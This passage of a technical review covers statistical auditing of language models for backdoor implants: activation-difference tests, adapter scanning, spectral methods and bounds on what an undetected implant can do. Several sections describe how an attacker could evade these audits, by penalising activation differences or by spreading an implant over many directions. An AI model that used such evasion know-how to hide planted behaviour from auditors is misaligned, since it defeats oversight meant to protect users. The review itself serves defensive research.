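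Triggers that have a meaning are easier to look for. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the harmless differences between the two, but it sees no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations still differ. The imitation removes much of the shift that harmless fine-tuning causes, which was the problem in the previous section.

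In one test, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts by how many standard deviations each group's disagreement was above the average. Prompts with the trigger scored 204, compared with about 6 for Harry Potter prompts that did not trigger the backdoor and about 3 for prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise.

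The auditor may need far fewer prompts if the implant also responds to prompts close in meaning to the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger but one in 200 is close to it, the auditor needs about 600 prompts instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of including a relevant one. But the response to a neighbouring prompt is much weaker, so it may not stand out. Even in a clean model, the highest of 518 independent Gaussian scores is typically about 3, so the score for obsession with other franchises would not be evidence of a backdoor by itself, though a score of 6 would be.

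The experiment may also overstate how often neighbours turn up by chance. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. The study measures where relevant groups rank within each suspect model, but not how often the method would flag clean models.

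Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205. But when the trigger is an arbitrary string, the researchers do not expect ordinary prompts to lead the auditor to it. On two models with a secret suffix that disabled their safety training, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with crimes such as terrorism and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the suffix. The clean model had gone through different safety training, so some disagreement with it on such requests was to be expected.

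They also tried to evade their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model for departing from the clean model's activations, both on prompts close to the trigger and on ordinary ones. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. The weakest moved the group to 31st, and the backdoor still worked on 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. However, some attackers would accept a 48% success rate, and the researchers tested this on only one backdoor.

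### Looking inside an adapter

An auditor who has a suspicious adapter as a separate file can look for the trigger in far fewer dimensions, because the adapter's matrix A reduces each input from thousands of numbers to a bottleneck of r numbers. If r is 8, the squared length of a clean whitened vector has a standard deviation of 4 in the bottleneck, compared with 90.5 in the full activation. A shift that adds 100 to the squared length is then 25 standard deviations instead of 1.1. The trigger may be stronger or weaker in the bottleneck than in the residual stream, but there is much less noise.

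Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, use the bottleneck to screen individual prompts. At each matrix to which the adapter is attached, they compute

M·log(1 + M/m),

where M is the largest size of the bottleneck activation at any token and m is its average over tokens. The score is high if the activation is large at a few tokens and small elsewhere, as they expected for a trigger. They run 40 clean prompts, keep the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least, and average the standardised scores.

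On 75 backdoored adapters for five models, the method rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. This success depended mostly on choosing the right matrices. The rejection rate for triggered prompts fell to 81% when the method monitored every matrix and to 55% when it monitored a random 5%. The rate was 92% when it measured the adapter's expanded output instead of the bottleneck.

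Obidov and colleagues designed the method to protect a model in use, where the floor doesn't matter because the attacker has to supply the trigger to do any harm. In an audit, false alarms are a serious problem. The method would reject about ten of 299 clean prompts, so a single rejection is weak evidence of an implant. If 1% of the prompts were triggered, the rejection rate would rise only from 3.4% to 4.4%. Detecting that increase with the usual error rates would take about 4,500 prompts, even if the auditor knew the clean rate exactly.

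A higher cutoff would reduce the false alarms, but the clean scores have a heavier upper tail than the Gaussian calculation predicts. The cutoff should have rejected about 0.1% of clean prompts but rejected 34 times as many. Calibrating on just 40 prompts from a different dataset may explain some of the excess. The method also hasn't been tested against an attacker who trains the adapter to avoid these spikes, a possibility Obidov and colleagues raise.

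### When the defender has the poisoned training data

The covariance route was first used against backdoors in image classifiers, in a setting much more favourable to the defender. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assumed that an attacker had added mislabelled images with a trigger to the training data, and that the defender had the whole training set, so the sample was certain to include the triggered examples.

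Their method takes the network's internal representations of all images with a given label, finds the direction of greatest variance, and removes the images that lie furthest out along it. The covariance of such a mixture contains the same term as above, ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the two means. They prove that the method can separate the two groups if, in whitened units,

a² ≥ 6/ε.

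This requires a shift of 11 at ε = 5% and 24.5 at ε = 1%. The condition is stricter than the BBP threshold because the shift must be large enough to identify the individual poisoned images, and it does not assume Gaussian data.

In the experiments, the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The method removed most of the poisoned images, and often all of them. In one of the harder cases it missed 57 of 250, but retraining on the remaining images still reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%.

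The spectral method can miss poisoned examples even when they make up a high share of the data, if the shift is small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images whose representations were close to those of clean images in the target class. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the method was allowed to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images. Attacks can also succeed with a low share of poisoned examples. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of computer code succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

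*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) made weak signatures easier to find by whitening the representations first. The defender has to estimate the covariance carefully, because the data include the poisoned examples. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that whitening with the ordinary sample covariance makes the variance equal in every direction, including the one the attacker used, so principal component analysis returns an arbitrary direction.

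SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a small share of unusual examples can't distort much. But the guarantee for this kind of method requires on the order of d²/ε² examples. For d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, that is about 170 billion, ignoring constants. An auditor who has a clean base model can avoid this requirement by estimating the covariance from clean activations.

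## Do the limits hold for real activations?

The prompt counts so far assume that clean activations are Gaussian, that the auditor knows their covariance, and that each activation comes from a separate prompt. Language models violate all three to some degree. Tests based on averages still work under most of these violations if the auditor takes some care. The eigenvalue cutoff is much less robust and flags clean models unless the auditor calibrates it further.

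### Massive activations

In most language models, a few tokens have activations far longer than all the others, and nearly all the extra length is in a handful of coordinates. Researchers call these massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early feed-forward blocks, which strongly amplify any token whose activation points in a particular direction. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the large values persist through the middle of the network. Mao, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether the block amplifies the token. In Qwen3-4B, the resulting vector points in almost the same direction whatever the input, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026).

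These few tokens can dominate the covariance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Leaving out the first token of each text changed this share greatly in some models and hardly at all in others.

| Share of variance along the leading direction | All tokens | Without the first token |
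|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 67% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

An auditor who records only the last token of each prompt will therefore rarely see a massive activation in GPT-2 or Llama. For Llama, this holds only if each prompt starts with the usual beginning-of-text marker. Without the marker, the share is still 91% after the first token is left out.

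The effect also depends on the layer and arises from training. In Pythia 160M, the leading direction accounts for 5% of the variance at the input, 93% a third of the way through and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, it accounts for 4–5% throughout. Changing the architecture may not prevent the effect. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave two small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the massive activations reappeared inside it.

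A massive activation looks much like a triggered implant to an auditor, because both are large shifts along a fixed direction that occur on a few inputs. A clean reference model will show the same massive activation, so the auditor can discount it. But massive activations can also hide a real implant. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the leading direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance at one layer. To have the same δ, a constant shift along that direction would have to be about 1,200 times as long as one along an average other direction. Only 0.8% of the tokens caused this concentration of variance, and all of them had activations more than 20 times the median length. If the auditor leaves these tokens out, no direction accounts for more than 2.9% of the variance, and the factor of 1,200 falls to at most 11.

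### Effective dimension

The participation ratio is a common measure of how many directions the activations really use. If the eigenvalues of the covariance are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

PR = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²,

which equals d if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models of GPT-2's size, with 768 dimensions, and found a participation ratio of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last one.

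Replacing d with 10 in the detection formulas would be a mistake, because after whitening all 768 directions have variance 1 and an attacker can use any of them. The auditor can save prompts by searching only the directions with the most variance, but the test then misses anything outside those directions. In the running example, searching 100 directions instead of 4,096 reduces the number of prompts needed to find a constant shift of δ = 0.5 from 1,234 to about 230.

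The participation ratio does matter for tests that skip whitening. The earlier formula for the unwhitened mean test can be rewritten as

n = 4.65·tr Σ/(a²·√PR),

where tr Σ is the total variance. If the squared length of the shift is 1% of the total variance, the test needs about 17 prompts when all 768 directions are equally variable and about 147 when the participation ratio is 10. The formula also assumes that the test statistic is roughly Gaussian, which is false if one direction dominates. The error is small in this case: a nominal false-positive rate of 5% becomes about 7%.

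### The threshold over an uneven background

The BBP threshold of √γ applies when every background direction has the same variance. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, allowed the background to have any distribution of variances. Suppose that the total variance along the planted direction is α and that t stands for the variance of a background direction. The corresponding sample eigenvalue is then close to

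φ(α) = α(1 + γ·average of t/(α − t)),

with the average taken over the background. *Generalized Four Moment Theorem and an Application to CLT for Spiked Eigenvalues* (2018) proves this formula under weaker conditions. The eigenvalue separates from the noise only if φ is increasing at α, which means that

γ·average of t²/(α − t)² < 1.

*Asymptotic joint distribution of extreme eigenvalues and trace* (2019) calls a spike that meets this condition "distant" and any other spike "close". If every t is 1, the condition reduces to θ > √γ.

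In the earlier example, 96 of 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1. If the auditor runs 4,096 prompts without whitening, the eigenvalues of a clean model form two groups, one from 0 to 3.9 and the other from about 73 to 134. An implant needs a total variance of about 115 to produce the largest eigenvalue. An implant in a quiet direction with a total variance of 3 produces an eigenvalue of about 4.4, which lies in the gap between the groups, so an auditor who looks only at the largest eigenvalue would miss it. The threshold for appearing in the gap is θ ≈ 1, the same as if the loud directions did not exist.

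Real spectra rarely have such a gap. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that the eigenvalues of last-token activations follow a power law, falling smoothly from very large to very small. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, calculated the threshold at γ = 0.25 for both kinds of background. The added variance had to be about half the largest background variance when all directions had equal variance, and 2.2 times the largest when the variances followed a power law.

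### Whitening with too few clean prompts

Whitening restores the simple threshold, but an auditor with fewer clean prompts than dimensions cannot invert the sample covariance, because some of its eigenvalues are zero.

Shrinkage avoids this by mixing the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. The inverse then exists, but in directions where the auditor has no data, the variance estimate is only a guess that the variance is typical. Suppose the auditor assumes a variance of 1 in a direction where it is actually 0.01. A shift of length 0.05 has a true δ of 0.5, but its size after this whitening is only 0.05, so the norm test needs about 100 times as many prompts. Partial whitening can still help reveal low-variance structure. When Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen 2.5 7B, regularised whitening reduced the reconstruction error outside the leading direction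 by 39%.

Another repair is to estimate only the loud directions and remove them. Because the estimates are slightly wrong, some of each direction remains. The formula for the eigenvector's cosine implies that a loud direction estimated from n₂ clean prompts leaves a spike of about d/n₂, almost regardless of how loud it was. With 1,000 clean prompts, each of the 96 loud directions leaves a false spike of about 4. These spikes become visible once the auditor runs about 260 prompts through the suspect model, even if that model is clean. With 40,960 clean prompts, each spike is 0.1 and stays hidden until the auditor runs about 410,000 prompts through the suspect model. A large clean sample therefore solves most of the problem, and an auditor who can run the base model can easily collect one. However, removing the loud directions also removes any implant that lies along them.

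### Why tokens are not separate samples

A hundred prompts of 500 tokens provide 50,000 activations, and it is tempting to set n = 50,000. Suppose that whitened activations from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1 in every coordinate. The variance of the overall average is then

1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9

times what it would be for independent activations. The effective sample size for the mean is 50,000/50.9, or about 980. Longer prompts would hardly increase it, because it can never exceed the number of prompts divided by the correlation, which is 1,000 here.

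The covariance is affected too. For 50,000 independent activations, the Marchenko–Pastur edge is 1.65. But the part that tokens in a prompt share adds variance in a different direction for each prompt, so a clean model has 100 eigenvalues between about 3.9 and 6.5, one for each prompt. An auditor who assumed independence would mistake these for 100 planted directions. About 1,700 independent activations would produce an edge of 6.5.

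The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, and the auditor has to measure the real value for each model and layer. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses a statistic that could help: the effective rank of the covariance between token positions, which is low when a few patterns account for most of the variation across tokens. The safest approach is to average each prompt's activations into one vector and count each prompt as one sample. The extra tokens still help detect a constant shift, because the averages vary less than single activations do. Delisle and Tan similarly calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole articles instead of tokens.

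### Heavy tails

The eigenvalue theorems hold for many distributions besides the Gaussian. They typically require each coordinate of the noise to have a bounded fourth moment, as in *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026). A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so its activations have finite moments of every order. Even so, when an auditor has only a few thousand prompts, one unusual prompt can change the result.

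Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a formula that shows how unusual it has to be. Adding a single direction of strength ℓ to a random matrix produces a separate eigenvalue if

ℓ > 1/G, where G is the average of 1/(b − λⱼ)

over the noise eigenvalues λⱼ, and b is their upper edge. With 4,096 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, b is 4 and the threshold is 2. One activation z contributes ‖z‖²/n to the sample covariance along its own direction, which is about 1 for an activation of normal length. An activation only 1.42 times the normal length is therefore enough to produce an outlier. If its length is twice the normal one, the eigenvalue is about 5.3, the same as for an implant with θ = 3.

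The auditor can check for this by splitting the prompts into two halves, because a direction that comes from a single prompt will appear in only one half. Scaling every activation to the same length also limits the influence of any one prompt. If the implant has a rare trigger, however, both remedies could discard or weaken the only evidence of it, because the triggered prompts are then the outliers.

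### Clean models have outliers too

The hardest problem is that a trained model has many real directions of high variance, and their eigenvalues separate from the noise just as a planted direction's would. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) plots more eigenvalues beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge at each successive depth of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such eigenvalues as signs of ordinary, task-relevant structure. Word frequency is one source of them. In the model from *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026), the k-th largest eigenvalue of the embeddings depends on how common the k-th token is.

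*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) found that inside the feed-forward layers of Llama-type models, the k-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to k to the power −1.1 to −1.3. For an exponent of −1.2, 4,096 dimensions and an average variance of 1, a rough calculation gives about 90 directions with a variance above 4, the largest near 880. An auditor who ran 4,096 prompts and used the simple edge of 4 would therefore get dozens of false alarms in a clean model. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that training makes eigenvalues fall off more slowly and that they fall off faster in deeper layers, so an exponent measured in one layer can't be used for another.

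Zhang and Wang measured the mismatch in 15 activation covariances from small image classifiers. The second-largest eigenvalue was between 5.3 and 73 times the edge implied by the average variance, whereas in simulated data the same calculation reproduced the edge to within 1%. They warn that a threshold that assumes a particular noise shape "has no calibrated null on real factors", which means that its false-positive rate is unknown. They did not test language models, but the power laws and massive activations suggest that the problem is at least as serious there.

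Whitening with the correct Σ would remove these natural outliers, but they return if the suspect model's prompts differ from the ones used to estimate Σ. If the new prompts double the variance along a natural direction, perhaps because more of them are about medicine, a clean model will have a spike of θ = 1. *Estimation of the number of spikes using a generalized spike population model* (2018) gives a method for counting spikes over an arbitrary background, but counting spikes cannot distinguish a planted direction from a natural one.

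### The simple formula applied to language models

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) used the Marchenko–Pastur law to detect hallucinations. It took a sliding window of recent tokens, joined the activations from several layers into one long vector per token, and computed the eigenvalues of the window's covariance. It derived 22 features from these eigenvalues, including their distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network then classified the sequence of features, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.94 across seven models.

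They justify the noise law by arguing that layer normalisation centres activations and equalises their variance, and that training leaves the dimensions only weakly correlated. Normalisation fixes the scale of each activation, but it does not remove correlations between coordinates, and Delisle and Tan's measurements show that these can be strong. The samples are also consecutive tokens, and the best windows had only 25 to 50 of them. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters has 3,072 dimensions per layer, so γ is 61 even with one layer and 50 tokens, and a spike would need 7.8 times the background variance to separate from the noise.

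The paper's formula for the threshold also contains a mistake. It defines θ as the variance added to a background of σ², but the condition it gives, θ > σ²(1 + √γ), applies to the total variance. The added variance only has to exceed σ²√γ. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* gives the same condition. The difference is small for a window of 50 tokens, but at γ = 0.01 the printed threshold is 11 times the correct one.

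None of this invalidates the detection results, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and did not use the threshold. Distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law can be a useful feature even if no clean activations follow that law. But an auditor looking for an unknown implant has no labelled examples and would have to rely on the threshold.

### A threshold that more data does not remove

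In the ordinary spiked model, any planted direction becomes detectable with enough prompts. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that the BBP transition disappears when the ratio of dimensions to observations goes to zero. Seddik proves that this does not hold in a simple model of attention with a finite vocabulary.

The model has a fixed table of V token vectors in d dimensions. Half of them are centred on a vector μ and half on −μ, and each has its own Gaussian noise. A sequence is a random series of tokens, and fixed attention weights average their vectors into one. The signal to be found is the direction of μ. Running more sequences averages out the randomness in which tokens appear, but the noise in the table stays the same because the same V vectors keep recurring. Even with unlimited sequences, the largest eigenvalue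 separates only if the extra variance along μ, as a multiple of the average background variance, exceeds

d/V + √(d/V).

With 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this threshold is about 0.21. With a finite number of sequences, there is a further barrier, and the noise eigenvalues no longer follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.

This makes little difference for audits with few prompts, because in the ordinary model a spike of 0.21 already takes about 92,000 prompts to reach the BBP threshold. The theorem also concerns only the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. An auditor who has a clean copy of the model knows the table and could subtract its contribution to the covariance. Real attention weights depend on the input, and real models have many layers, so the figure of 0.21 is not a prediction for any actual model. The theorem does show that structure shared by all prompts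 can act as noise that sampling more prompts cannot remove.

### Calibrating against data

If no formula gives the right cutoff, the auditor can try to estimate one from data. Gupta proposes a permutation test for weight changes. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the entries of the weight difference or flips their signs at random, recomputes the largest eigenvalue each time, and compares the original eigenvalue with these values. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the entries but destroys any low-rank pattern among them. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses shuffled weight matrices in a similar way and argues that they should follow the Marchenko–Pastur law even if the entries are not Gaussian.

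The same method is misleading for activations. Shuffling each coordinate across prompts destroys the natural correlations along with any planted one, so the test detects any structure in the activations and would flag every trained model. Shuffling also breaks up unusually long activations, which makes the null distribution too narrow. Gupta considers activations the weaker basis for detection for a related reason. The auditor has to distinguish a spike from an edge that depends on the model and has to be estimated.

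A better permutation keeps each activation intact and shuffles the model labels. The auditor pools the activations from the clean and suspect models, reassigns them to two groups at random, and recomputes the difference between the groups. This preserves outliers and heavy tails, and it also preserves the dependence between tokens if all the activations from a prompt are reassigned together. The test has the correct false-positive rate under the hypothesis that both sets of activations have the same distribution. But a different mix of prompts or harmless fine-tuning also violates that hypothesis, so the test can reject it even when no direction was planted.

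To account for harmless fine-tuning, the auditor again needs a control trained with the same recipe. Gupta recommends also scaling the control's weight change to match the overall size of the suspect's, so that the test does not merely detect longer training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) made a comparison of this type by running 1,000 persona descriptions through a Qwen3 model, a version trained on secure code and a version trained on insecure code. Insecure training had only a small and uneven effect on the participation ratio across most of the 94 layers, but in the final layers the insecure version used clearly fewer directions.

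The control also cancels a bias in the measurement. With 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the measured participation ratio would be about 800 instead of 4,096 if every direction had the same variance. All three versions share this bias, so the auditor can compare them with each other but not with a theoretical value. For the same reason, a cutoff set from controls applies only to the layer, prompts and sample size used to set it.

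## How much can an undetected implant change what the model does?

Even the best-calibrated test will miss implants below some strength. But a weak implant has a limited effect on the model, and a defender can calculate that limit. If the audit would have caught any implant strong enough to do serious harm, missing weaker ones may be acceptable.

### A bound for linear outputs

Suppose an output is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, y = g′x, where g is the vector of weights. The difference between two next-token logits has this form at the last layer, apart from a final normalisation step. In a clean model, the standard deviation of y across prompts is √(g′Σg).

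A constant implant adds a·u to every activation, where u is the planted direction before whitening. This moves the output by a·g′u, which is the inner product of the vectors Σ^(1/2)g and a·Σ^(−1/2)u. Their lengths are √(g′Σg) and δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

|change in y| ≤ δ·√(g′Σg).

An implant of strength δ can move the output by at most δ times the output's natural standard deviation across prompts. This bound is a calculation for a linear output and a constant implant, not a published theorem about language models. It holds for every linear output, so the defender does not need to know which one the attacker wanted to change. The defender can estimate a single output's natural standard deviation to within about 5% from 200 clean prompts.

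Combining the bound with the earlier sample sizes gives the largest shift that can escape reliable detection. A shift escapes reliable detection if a test with a 5% false-positive rate has less than a 95% chance of detecting it.

| Largest shift that can escape, in natural standard deviations (d = 4,096) | 100 prompts | 1,234 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction known | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
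| 10,000 candidates | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Direction unknown | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

These bounds are worst cases. For any given output, some direction reaches the bound, but a random whitened direction in 4,096 dimensions typically moves that output only 1/64 as far.

Engineers have derived similar limits for industrial control systems. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers an attacker who replaces a controller's commands to a machine. It calls an attack ε-stealthy if no detector with a miss rate below a fixed level can make its false-alarm rate fall faster than e^(−εk) after k measurements. It then derives how much such an attack can worsen the controller's estimate of the machine's state, whatever detector the controller uses. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (Fang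 and Zhu, 2020) studies the same trade-off and measures stealth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. For a constant implant, this divergence is δ²/2 per prompt, so an ε-stealthy implant can move a linear output by at most √(2ε) times its natural standard deviation. These rates describe very long observation and leave out the extra prompts that a short audit needs when the direction is unknown.

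### Small nudges and dramatic acts

Whether half a standard deviation matters depends on the behaviour. A limit on how often a behaviour occurs follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because the behaviour can itself serve as a test: flag the model whenever the behaviour occurs. No test separates altered activations from clean ones better than the matched filter does. If a clean model shows the behaviour on a share p of prompts, a model with a constant implant therefore shows it on at most a share

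Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + δ).

This calculation assumes that the activations are Gaussian and that the rest of the model works as before and depends only on the activation the auditor recorded. It does not assume that the behaviour depends linearly on that activation.

| Frequency in the clean model | Highest frequency after 1,234 prompts (δ = 0.5) | Highest frequency after 100 prompts (δ = 1.76) |
|---|---|---|
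| 50% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 95,000 | about 1 in 700 |

An undetected implant can change the most decisions when the model's choices are close. Suppose companies use a model to choose between two equally good suppliers, and a clean model picks each half the time. At δ = 0.5, an implant could change about 190,000 of every million decisions without making any single decision look strange.

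A rare, dramatic act is harder to produce this way. A constant implant needs a δ of at least 4.75 to make a one-in-a-million act happen half the time, and the norm test would detect that with 14 prompts. But a smaller implant that raises the rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 95,000 could still be unacceptable if the act is disastrous and the model answers millions of prompts a day.

An attacker who wants the model to take a single dramatic action has more reason to use a trigger. The shift on prompts containing the trigger can then be as large as the attacker likes. An audit that never includes the trigger in its prompts cannot bound how much the implant changes the model's behavior when the trigger is present.

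### Where the bounds fail

Research on steering gives some support for treating outputs as linear. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that a model represents concepts as directions, and derives from this that the log-odds of one concept over another change in proportion to the size of the shift. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a simplified transformer in which a shift changes the token scores linearly. They prove that the probability of the intended concept rises along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. Most individual tokens, however, become more likely up to some strength and less likely beyond it, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier. Tests on eleven language models supported these predictions.

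Larger shifts can have abrupt effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering towards autonomy or deference had a steadily growing effect until the model's output suddenly collapsed. Steering towards tool use made the model worse at intermediate strengths, then pushed it into a different, stable pattern of behaviour. Steering for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed the model's normal behaviour. The paper concludes that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, because the deference vector broke the model at a multiplier where the autonomy vector did not. That comparison is weak evidence, since the deference vector was 2.7 times as long.

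Jumps like these break the linear bound, because an output that hardly varies on clean prompts may still change sharply just outside the range of clean activations. The bound on frequencies still holds if its assumptions do. At δ = 0.5, most altered activations fall within the clean range, so a jump outside it would rarely occur.

Both bounds fail if the attacker changes something the auditor did not record. An audit of layer 20 gives no information about an implant at layer 30. Small shifts at many layers can also add up in the residual stream, so a bound on the model's output has to come from a late layer.

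The same problem arises across tokens. Suppose an implant shifts the activations at each of 100 tokens by 0.5, and the tokens have the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier. The effective δ is then about 1.5 for any output that averages over them. An auditor who records all 100 tokens can detect this larger shift, but one who records only the last token will underestimate how much the implant can change the output.

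### Spreading an implant over several directions

Dividing a constant shift among several directions does not hide it from the norm test. But if an implant varies from prompt to prompt, dividing it into parts that vary independently can help hide it from a test of the largest eigenvalue, which responds only to the strongest part.

Gupta works out the consequence for weight changes. The model treats a change to a weight matrix as diffuse noise plus a signal along r directions, with spikes θ₁ to θᵣ that add up to a fixed energy τ. If the directions share the energy equally, each spike is τ/r, and it shows in the eigenvalues only if r is below the critical rank

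r* = τ/√γ.

Here γ is the ratio of the matrix's shorter side to its longer one, so running more prompts does not change it. At τ = 4, the critical rank is 4 for a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix and 6.6 for an 11,008 × 4,096 feed-forward matrix. A high-rank change is still detectable if enough of its energy is in one direction.

This would separate harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones only if harmless ones spread the same energy over many more directions, which Gupta assumes but does not test. Gupta also doesn't claim that the test would work against an attacker who knows about it.

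Later measurements of ordinary fine-tunes count against the assumption. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) trained two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and computer code, among other data. Altaf measured the stable rank of each weight change, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. A low value means a few directions dominate. For these three kinds of data, the stable rank was 78–94% below that of random noise. Wikipedia text with its word order scrambled produced the most concentrated changes, with up to 21% of the energy in one direction.

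Altaf also examined thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every weight change had tens to hundreds of directions stronger than the strongest one in a random matrix of the same size. A test calibrated against noise would therefore flag ordinary fine-tunes. Altaf measured no misaligned models, so harmful changes could still be more concentrated than harmless ones of equal energy.

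The same arithmetic applies to activations, with γ = d/n. In the running example, an implant that adds a variance of 4 along one direction reaches the BBP threshold at 256 prompts. If the same variance is split equally among four directions, the implant reaches the threshold at 4,096 prompts. Splitting the variance equally among r directions multiplies the number of prompts needed by r².

A test that uses all the eigenvalues might still detect the implant. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2018), in *Signal Detection in High Dimension*, extended their power calculations to several spikes, all below the threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, the highest possible power is

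1 − Φ(1.645 − √W), with W = −½ Σᵢⱼ ln(1 − θᵢθⱼ/γ),

if the auditor knows the scale of the noise. The sum runs over all pairs of spikes, including each spike with itself. If the auditor does not know the scale, each logarithm gains an extra term θᵢθⱼ/γ, which makes W smaller. These limits hold for every test that treats all directions alike.

The table applies the formulas to the implant with a total extra variance of 4, at 4,096 prompts.

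| Power at a 5% false-positive rate | 5 directions | 8 directions | 16 directions | 64 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| John's test, noise scale unknown | 48% | 26% | 13% | 6% |
| Best test, noise scale unknown | 71% | 29% | 13% | 6% |
| Best test, noise scale known | 97% | 92% | 89% | 88% |

If the auditor knows the noise scale, spreading the variance over more directions gains the attacker little. The eigenvalues' expected sum still rises by 4, and power levels off at 88%. But as with a single spike, the scale is realistically unknown, and power then falls towards 5%. The theorem assumes a fixed number of directions as d grows, so the column for 64 directions is only a rough guide.

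Spreading the implant over several directions also weakens its effect on any one output. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the implant adds at most θ times an output's natural variance, where θ is now the largest of its spikes. An extra variance of 4 can make an output's standard deviation 2.2 times as large if it is concentrated in one direction, but can increase it by at most 12% if it is spread equally over 16. The attacker can still make small changes to many outputs at once, and a behaviour that depends on all of them could change more than any single output does.

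### Must a consequential implant be visible?

For constant implants, the calculations largely support the view that a behaviour strong enough to matter must leave a detectable trace. Raising a behaviour's frequency from 1% to 50% requires a δ of at least 2.33, which the norm test would detect with fewer than 60 prompts, even if the direction is unknown.

Some experiments also link the trace to the behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, training on fewer documents weakened the trace, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. However, the traces were weaker and only partly detectable in models adapted to a somewhat broader domain.

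The opposing view is that activations naturally vary so much that harmful behaviour can fall within the normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It identifies a direction in three open models that runs from the usual assistant persona to characters such as hermits and ghosts. Therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness moved the unaltered models' activations far from the assistant end. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, the further a role-play had moved the model from the assistant end, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next turn.

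The researchers then kept the activations of two models from falling below the 25th percentile along this direction, which is close to the average for normal assistant replies. This reduced harmful answers to jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability benchmarks. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, even though the activations at the restricted layers no longer had unusually low values along this direction. Those activations may have been unusual in some other direction.

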